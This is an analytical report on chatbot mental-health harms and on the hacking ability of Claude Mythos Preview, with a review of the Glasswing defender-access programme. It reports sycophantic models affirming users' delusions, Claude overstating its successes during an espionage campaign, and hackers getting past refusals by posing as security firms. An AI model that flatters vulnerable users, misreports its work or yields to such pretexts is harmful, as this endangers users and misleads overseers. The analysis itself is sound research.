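At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet users of the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is relevant to the April update because ratings collected after a single conversation overstate how much people will like a warm model a month later.

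Warmth had no detectable effect on users' emotional health. The estimated difference was zero, and the confidence interval excluded effects larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. People assigned to emotional topics ended in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so the emotional conversations may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

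*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It paid 625 active American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either one day or two weeks, chosen at random, and reports the result in its title. Participants already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, which may be why stopping made a difference when a few assigned minutes of use in the other trials did not. But 84% of them used it mostly for productivity, so the result may have little to do with confiding in a chatbot. They may have socialized more because they asked colleagues for help instead. Participants also knew whether they had stopped, and the study took only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to AI.

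None of these trials can establish how chatbots affect people in crisis. At OpenAI's estimated rates, a sample of 981 ordinary users would include about one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and one or two with explicit suicidal plans. Even if a chatbot doubled the danger to these people, the trial's average results would barely change.

### Clinical records and lawsuits

Evidence about people who were already ill comes mainly from their doctors. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots identified 38 whose use appeared to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. These figures don't establish the rate of harm. PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms* explains that doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the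 search must have missed cases, and that some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway.

Individual case reports have the same weakness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot affirmed their delusions, but drugs were the main cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description and not an established diagnosis, and that the reports so far cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because a sycophantic model offers support without the gentle challenge that therapists combine with it.

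The lawsuits contain far more detail, but most of it is allegation. The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Orlins's newsletter article *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* is sympathetic to the family but summarises both sides. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family find out, and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. They say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI replied that he used the product without parental consent, got round its safeguards by saying he was inventing a character, and was referred to crisis resources more than 100 times.

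Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that led to hospital care. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. That month Florida became the first US state to sue the company, alleging that it had concealed serious risks.

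Two later complaints bear on the remedies. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, talked with GPT-4o during a manic episode in 2025. He alleges that it endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later encouraged him towards suicide, which he attempted and survived. OpenAI could argue that it has already removed the cause, since it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. That argument is harder to make about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and retrained its newer model. His parents' complaint, reported in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), alleges that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them. It is one of three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group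 acting for the families, announced in October 2026.

Even when conversation logs prove what a chatbot wrote, they cannot show what the user would have done without it. Settlements also leave that question open. Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, agreed in January 2026 to settle a suit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, so no jury decided what part its product had played.

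### Retrained answers and crisis referrals

In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress, avoid confirming delusions and encourage people to seek human help. It estimated that in real conversations, answers falling short of its standards had fallen by 65% on psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% on emotional reliance. It also reported that clinicians comparing answers to difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the retrained GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On automated tests, it said, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania.

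The last jump looks enormous partly because of how OpenAI chose the new tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. An older model will do poorly on a collection of its own failures, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The failure rates also don't describe ordinary conversations, which are much easier. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77% of judgements.

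More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, but their involvement doesn't amount to outside confirmation, because OpenAI recruited them, wrote the standards, picked the conversations and published the results. Independent researchers have confirmed that the original problem existed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that chatbots given invented cases responded inappropriately by clinical standards. To check whether the new models are better, outsiders would need to run conversations of their own choosing through both the old and new models.

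Long conversations need particular attention. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks, so testers who judge isolated answers can miss the danger. OpenAI tested long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its models stayed reliable in more than 95% of them. However, it assessed only what the models wrote, not how users fared afterwards.

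OpenAI also widened access to crisis helplines and began switching sensitive conversations to safer models. Its October report gives no separate result for either step. The Raine case suggests that counting referrals would not be enough, because ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times, if OpenAI's account is right.

### Parental controls, age estimates and California's law

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use it, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Unlike a helpline number, an alert notifies an adult. But the system works only if the parents know about it and the teenager accepts the link and does not open another account. OpenAI's October figures cover the model's answers, not whether alerts reached parents in time.

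Age estimation is meant to cover children whose parents have done nothing. OpenAI began introducing it widely in January 2026. Software uses account details and behaviour to guess whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter rules. Adults it misjudges can prove their age, for instance with a selfie. The system's value depends on the share of teenagers it misses and the share of adults it wrongly restricts, which can be measured only by testing it on people whose ages are known. Even a correct age doesn't guarantee safe answers, and Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT knew their son was 15.

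California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and exempts those that only do things like customer service. Operators must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law is a mild intervention by Kapoor and Narayanan's test, because it leaves chatbots on the market and was passed by an ordinary legislature.

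The law will also produce some evidence that does not depend on a company's goodwill. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will show whether operators follow the procedure, but a high number of referrals could mean good detection, many false alarms or more users in crisis. To learn whether referrals save lives, the state would have to find out what happened to users after they were referred.

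### Adults who want to be left alone

Many adults resent these safeguards, with some reason. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who were chosen to mirror the British population, had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. Some people say it helps. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one participant credited AI advice with making it easier to get along with others and avoid conflict. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a further analysis of the trial by MIT and OpenAI, found an advantage for such support only when people had chosen it. A safeguard that refuses to discuss grief, or switches users to a stiffer model while they are confiding in the chatbot, could take valuable support away from someone who has nobody else to talk to.

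Some safeguards take much more away from users than others. Making a model less eager to please takes away little. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated cold and warm versions equally helpful, and came to like the colder ones more over the month. The participants were not in crisis, so the finding may not hold for the people who most need comfort, but it suggests that retraining can protect many users without driving the others away. A model can also stay in the conversation while declining to confirm a delusion, such as the belief that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts.

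Alerts and cut-offs need a much higher standard of proof, because so many alarms are likely to be false. A needless message to a 15-year-old's parent is usually an acceptable mistake, but the same message about an adult could reveal a private illness to an abusive partner. Lines has asked the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, which seems the worst option. It would cut people off just after they had admitted to a suicidal thought, as well as people who were mourning a friend or really were writing a novel.

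## Claude Mythos Preview: whether a new hacking capability appeared

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The worry this time was the model's ability, whereas crude trading programs were enough to cause the flash crash, and the chatbot that fed users' delusions did so just by flattering them. Anthropic's system card, which reports the company's own tests, describes the model as a "step-change" in finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first.

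If Mythos Preview improved on a hacking ability that earlier models already had, governments could have predicted the improvement by extending the trend from those models, and they can do the same for the next model. The trend would have been of little use for predicting a new ability.

Hacking of this kind takes two skills, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as taking control of the machine. Someone who can make a program crash has found a flaw but may still be far from writing an exploit. Much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arises because some people are talking about finding flaws and others about writing exploits.

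### What the British tests found

The best-known independent results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level exercises 73% of the time. No model had completed one before April 2025.

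Those exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

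AISI's test was easier than a real attack. Its staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

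A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

### The arithmetic of long attacks

The rise from no complete attacks to three in ten could reflect a new ability, or steady improvement on a task with many steps. If each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability, p, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, the chance of completing the attack is p³².

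| Chance of success on each step | Failures per 100 steps | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 0.97 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 72% |

A model whose success rate per step improves from 0.80 to 0.90 still almost never finishes an attack, so counting only complete attacks would miss the improvement. A smaller improvement, from 0.90 to 0.97, multiplies complete attacks by eleven. By the same formula, finishing 3 attempts in 10 requires a success rate of about 0.963 per step, and finishing 6 in 10 requires about 0.984. The newer version of Mythos Preview would therefore have doubled its complete attacks by improving about two percentage points at each step.

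The two-point rise in the success rate per step means that failures fell from 3.7 to 1.6 per hundred steps, a drop of more than half. The gain looks small if we count successes and large if we count failures, but the owner of the network cares only about complete attacks.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model that finishes 3 in 10 might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so two equally able versions could easily score 3 and 6. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", where the earlier one had failed, is better evidence that it was stronger.

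The formula wrongly assumes that all steps are equally hard and that a run ends at its first failure. With a p of 0.963, it predicts an average of about 18 completed steps, but AISI observed 22. The seven unfinished runs must have averaged nearly 18 steps, while the formula predicts about 12 for them. We would expect this if the early steps are easy and runs get stuck at a few hard ones later.

In the extreme case, the model might be certain to complete 31 of the steps and have a 30% chance of completing the remaining one. It would still finish 3 of 10 attempts, but any improvement would have to come from that one step, which might well involve a skill that earlier models lacked. The totals aren't enough to distinguish this from slow improvement on every step. That would require seeing where each run of each model stopped.

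The steps aren't independent either. A model that misunderstands the network early on may keep making mistakes, and a password it finds at step 10 may help with several later steps. It can also retry a failed step, so p is the chance of getting past a step before the budget runs out. AISI found that results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money could raise p without waiting for a better model.

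The formula is still useful for thinking about defence. If defenders had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of noticing and removing the intruder at each step, a model that otherwise finishes 60% of its attacks would finish about 12%. Small obstacles add up over a long attack, just as small gains for the attacker do. This supports the ordinary measures that AISI recommends, such as installing updates promptly, controlling access tightly and keeping good logs.

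### The older argument about emergence

Researchers had this argument before Mythos Preview existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

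Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these tasks gave no credit for partly correct answers. A long sum then counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that gradually improves on each digit will fail almost every long sum before its score rises sharply, just as p³² stays near zero until p is close to 1. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

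The results are similar on ExploitBench, a test built around 41 repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model is shown a flaw and has to write an exploit. The test divides that work into 16 goals, the hardest of which is to run any code the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the hardest goal for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it in the standard set-up, although one did so twice when run with its developer's own software. By that measure, the ability seems to have appeared suddenly. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites scores from an American government body that give credit for partial progress. On those, Mythos Preview got 57.2 and GPT-5.5 got 40.7, which is a clear lead but does not suggest a new ability.

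Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a model's score can jump even when its underlying ability improves smoothly. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasters, because careful measurement can then give warning, as AISI's count of completed steps did. If Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, the simple formula would put its chance of a complete attack at about one in five, so the first success by a slightly better model was not very surprising. Defenders have less reason for comfort, because when an attack achieves nothing until its last step, even a smooth improvement in skill can cause a large increase in harm.

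### Ahead of the trend, or on it

AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. To measure the pace, its researchers had estimated how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, then worked out the length of task at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed above both trends.

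It is hard to say how far the two models exceed the earlier trend, because the tests included too few long tasks. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. According to Epoch, some people saw no difference between the two models because several published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several tests were so easy for both models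 that they hid the gap.

Most of these tests measure exploit-writing, where the gain is clearest. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 repaired flaws in widely used software, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157, each within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran both models itself, and the usual protections were switched off for the test. But most of the test's designers came from universities, and a tenfold difference is too large to attribute to bias in Anthropic's favor.

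A test on the Firefox browser suggests some caution about such totals, because many successes can come from a few flaws. Mythos Preview made five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes and did far better than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found that almost all of its successful attempts used the same two flaws, wherever they started. In a second test with those two flaws removed, Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors. Across both tests, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

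The evidence on finding flaws is much more mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said that it found no new classes of flaw. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools his project had already used. A security start-up, AISLE, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, although recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still save a great deal of human work.

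This distinction weakens the reassurance that Kapoor and Narayanan offer in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They point out that fuzzers and other automated tools have long outdone people at finding bugs. That is a good argument about finding flaws, but a fuzzer mostly reports that a program crashed, and someone then has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash. This work used to require scarce experts, and Mythos Preview does it much better than earlier models.

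Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, as saying that the model is "tuned to particular things" and isn't even better at biology than the model before it. Marcus has also used Epoch's general index, which covers many kinds of test besides hacking, to argue that the model is close to the existing trend. The model could still have a 7-month lead in hacking, because averaging over many subjects dilutes a leap in one of them. Anthropic's own general index does bend upwards at Mythos Preview, though how sharply depends heavily on which tests are included and how the line is drawn.

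Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, followed in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes it as only modestly better at hacking tasks. Mythos Preview's leap therefore looks more like a one-off than part of a faster trend, but two months is a very short time to judge by.

### Whether Anthropic trained the model to hack

An ability can also be called "emergent" because the developer never aimed for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. Mosk repeats this as fact, citing Anthropic.

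*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post published four days after the announcement, doubts that a new hacking capability appeared. It suggests that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to get serious training in carrying out and defending against cyberattacks through reinforcement learning. This kind of reward-based training, which had made GPT-4o flatter its users, suits hacking very well because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded without a human judge. The post offers no inside evidence, and Anthropic keeps the details of the training private. Anthropic's system card attributes the upward bend in its general index to particular advances by human researchers, which the company declines to describe.

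If hacking skill comes from deliberate training, a developer could leave that training out and still build a good programming assistant. That would be an easy precaution that doesn't require halting development. If the skill comes with general competence at code, every company that improves its programming assistant will also produce a model that is better at hacking, even if it doesn't want to. GPT-5.5's performance doesn't show which explanation is right, since OpenAI might have trained for hacking too. Anthropic's account seems plausible to me, because someone who understands code well enough to repair a flaw already understands most of what they need to exploit it. But a model that was "not explicitly trained" to hack could still have had a lot of training on related tasks.

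### Attacks that people carried out with earlier models

Hackers were using Claude before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used it for espionage. Tangermann, in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI*, writes that the hackers infiltrated dozens of targets, but Anthropic said the group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did most of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions, though it sometimes claimed successes it hadn't had. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for legitimate security firms.

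Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* summarises two more cases that came to light in February 2026. Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government. Amazon announced that Russian hackers had used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls around the world.

All of this was direct harm of a familiar type, and none of it required an ability like that of Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues say that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely write exploits even in simulations with most defences switched off. Attackers don't need new exploits if their targets have left old weaknesses open, as many have. AI may have reduced the amount of skilled labour an attack requires, which would matter more for a lone hacker than for a state, which can hire experts anyway.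 None of these reports shows what the same people would have achieved without AI, so any estimate of the marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what attackers could already do, remains a guess.

The responses did not restrict AI development. Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to the espionage campaign and notified victims and the authorities. This ended the use Anthropic could see, but a state-backed group can open new accounts, switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

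For later models, Anthropic developed monitors that read signals inside the model as it works and sort suspicious requests into three categories. The first covers requests that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as building a computer worm. The second covers exploit-writing, which has some honest uses but could do great damage, and the third covers looking for flaws, which is usually honest work. In models for general release, the company planned to block all requests in the first category and most in the second. It blocked none of the three in Mythos Preview, because the vetted organisations with access needed them for defence.

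This is a sensible way to divide up the requests, but it has the same weakness that the spies exploited. A monitor can detect a request for an exploit more easily than it can tell whether the user is defending the system or attacking it. Checking who users are before giving them access helps, but it shuts out honest researchers who can't prove their credentials. It also helps only while companies that check their users are the only ones with models this capable. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

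## Project Glasswing: giving defenders access first

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to let the owners of important software search it for flaws with Mythos Preview while most attackers lacked such a tool. If other companies were going to match the model within about a year, the owners had about that long.

### Who got access, and on what terms

The first group was twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. They could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many had been doing so for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic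 promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

One early find shows why software makers wanted the model. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many products use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

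On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements first, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that this brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this advanced, which would mean the programme had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

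OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies users' identities and gives them more freedom the more OpenAI trusts them, whereas Anthropic picked organisations. The first participants announced in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) ranged from large enterprises to open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers. In June, the company's most permissive hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was still open only to vetted security firms and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

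OpenAI argued for wider access on the grounds that attackers don't need the best models. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said that even mid-tier systems give attackers a meaningful advantage, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If she is right, keeping the strongest model from most defenders leaves them weaker against attacks that are already happening. Anthropic would reply that a model that can write exploits by itself is different from one that helps with phishing emails, and that nobody yet had filters good enough to release one. Six months later the two companies had much the same approach. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme that security teams could apply to, and moved the Glasswing members into its least restricted tier.

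### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The partners search their own code for vulnerabilities and fix them. For open-source software, Anthropic does much of the searching and then has to persuade someone else to fix what it finds.

The model first identifies a candidate flaw, which may be a crash or only a suspicion. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the code's maintainers. Anthropic sends unchecked candidates directly to maintainers who prefer them. The maintainers then write and release a patch. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner, to give users time to update. Users remain at risk from the flaw until they install the patch, and nobody in the programme counts installations.

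Anthropic has to keep its findings secret until they are patched, but this makes the programme hard to check. To partly solve this, it keeps a public ledger of hashes, short fingerprints computed from the details of each finding. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed them since posting it. Until then, outsiders mostly have to trust its totals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and called the refusal to release details a big problem.

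### Firms with access and firms without

The best independent evidence on the programme comes from a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. It relies on the public catalogue of software flaws, which lists each disclosed flaw with a number, a date and a severity score.

Disclosures were rising almost everywhere, so to isolate the effect of access, Mosk compared 13 firms that had it (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so the exclusion had nothing to do with how any of these firms handled flaws in 2026. In an invented example, firms with access go from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while Chinese firms go from 2 to 3. The first group triples and the second grows by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling of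 disclosures. The method is right only if both groups would have grown by the same proportion without access. They had done so in the months before access, and when Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

From October 2025 to September 2026, disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month for a typical firm that had previously disclosed 29 a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. The increase was about as large for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on whether a user has permission to do something. Mosk also used a comparison group that included Russian companies, but the results did not change because the data covered only nine Russian firms, with ten flaws between them.

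He found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. For flaws that outside researchers had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes such findings to software makers, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Even before they had access, though, the makers fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days.

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so a surge in disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but much of this fall reflects the growth in disclosures. If attackers use 14 of 1,000 published flaws, and disclosures then grow to 2,200 while attackers still use 14, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.6% even though no attacks were prevented. The counts suggest that this is roughly what happened.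 The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to a second comparison group of large firms from outside China, and the Glasswing firms continued to disclose about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

The unchanged count is still fairly good news, because it gives no sign that the additional disclosures helped attackers. But the numbers are small. They rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction. The programme's larger aim was for defenders to fix flaws that attackers were about to find. If that had already worked, there should have been fewer zero-days, which are flaws already being exploited when they become public. The Glasswing firms had about four a month both before and after. Attackers had probably prepared most of the later ones before April, so six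 months may be too soon to tell.

Other data also suggest, in line with Mosk's finding, that exploitation was flat. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, said in an August interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, although the number of published ones was far higher. Attacks therefore held steady across the industry, most of which had no access to Mythos Preview, so Glasswing can't explain much of this.

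Outside researchers, who did not get access to the model, responded to the new competition by looking for flaws in other firms' code. Many of them earn rewards for reporting flaws in companies' products. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. If the shift lasts, firms that never used the model benefit too. The effect per person is small, however, since a researcher who had concentrated on Glasswing code found about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may also have begun before the launch.

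### How much of the rise belongs to the model

Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms from outside China, less than the headline figure. Many of these firms are closer to the Glasswing firms in size. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined in the June expansion, so it doesn't show what the figure would have been by September. The gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at about 27% in the first and 68% in the second, so the shorter period probably explains some of the difference between the two estimates.

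A bigger difficulty is that the firms' own security teams account for only about a third of the total rise in flaws found, or two fifths on a broader definition. Their finds went from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is strong evidence that they had a much better tool. But reports from outside also roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have worked for other partners, but most presumably had no access to Mythos Preview. If people with ordinary AI tools focused on famous American products and paid less attention to Chinese ones, Mosk's method would count their finds as an effect of Glasswing too. It seems safe to say that access greatly increased what firms found in their own code, but it may not have doubled the total.

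Anthropic also chose large, capable companies, which may be unusually good at using any new tool. A small software firm with the same access might have found just as many flaws but had nobody to fix them.

### The queue in open-source software

Finding flaws has always been only part of the problem for open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes totals from its own scanning of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

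| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. There was also a backlog before reporting, since the outside firms had checked only one candidate flaw in six. More than 4,000 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers by that route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. Meanwhile, others, including attackers, can find the same flaws.

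As of May, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) had been patched, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons: the usual 90 days had not yet passed, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. The 90 days have since passed. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, more than 960 of those 1,596 would still have been unpatched over five months later. Anthropic has since removed some reports from its count as duplicates, so the true number is lower, but the overload is clearly more than a delay at the start.

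VulnCheck's count of repairs is lower still. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 202 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 421. By 2 November the ledger showed 217 fixed, about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026). Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice by September, so slow bookkeeping may explain part of the gap. The ledger gained only 15 fixes in eight weeks while the dashboard gained about 200. The dashboard's higher figure, 629, is therefore probably nearer the number of repairs, but outsiders can't verify it flaw by flaw.

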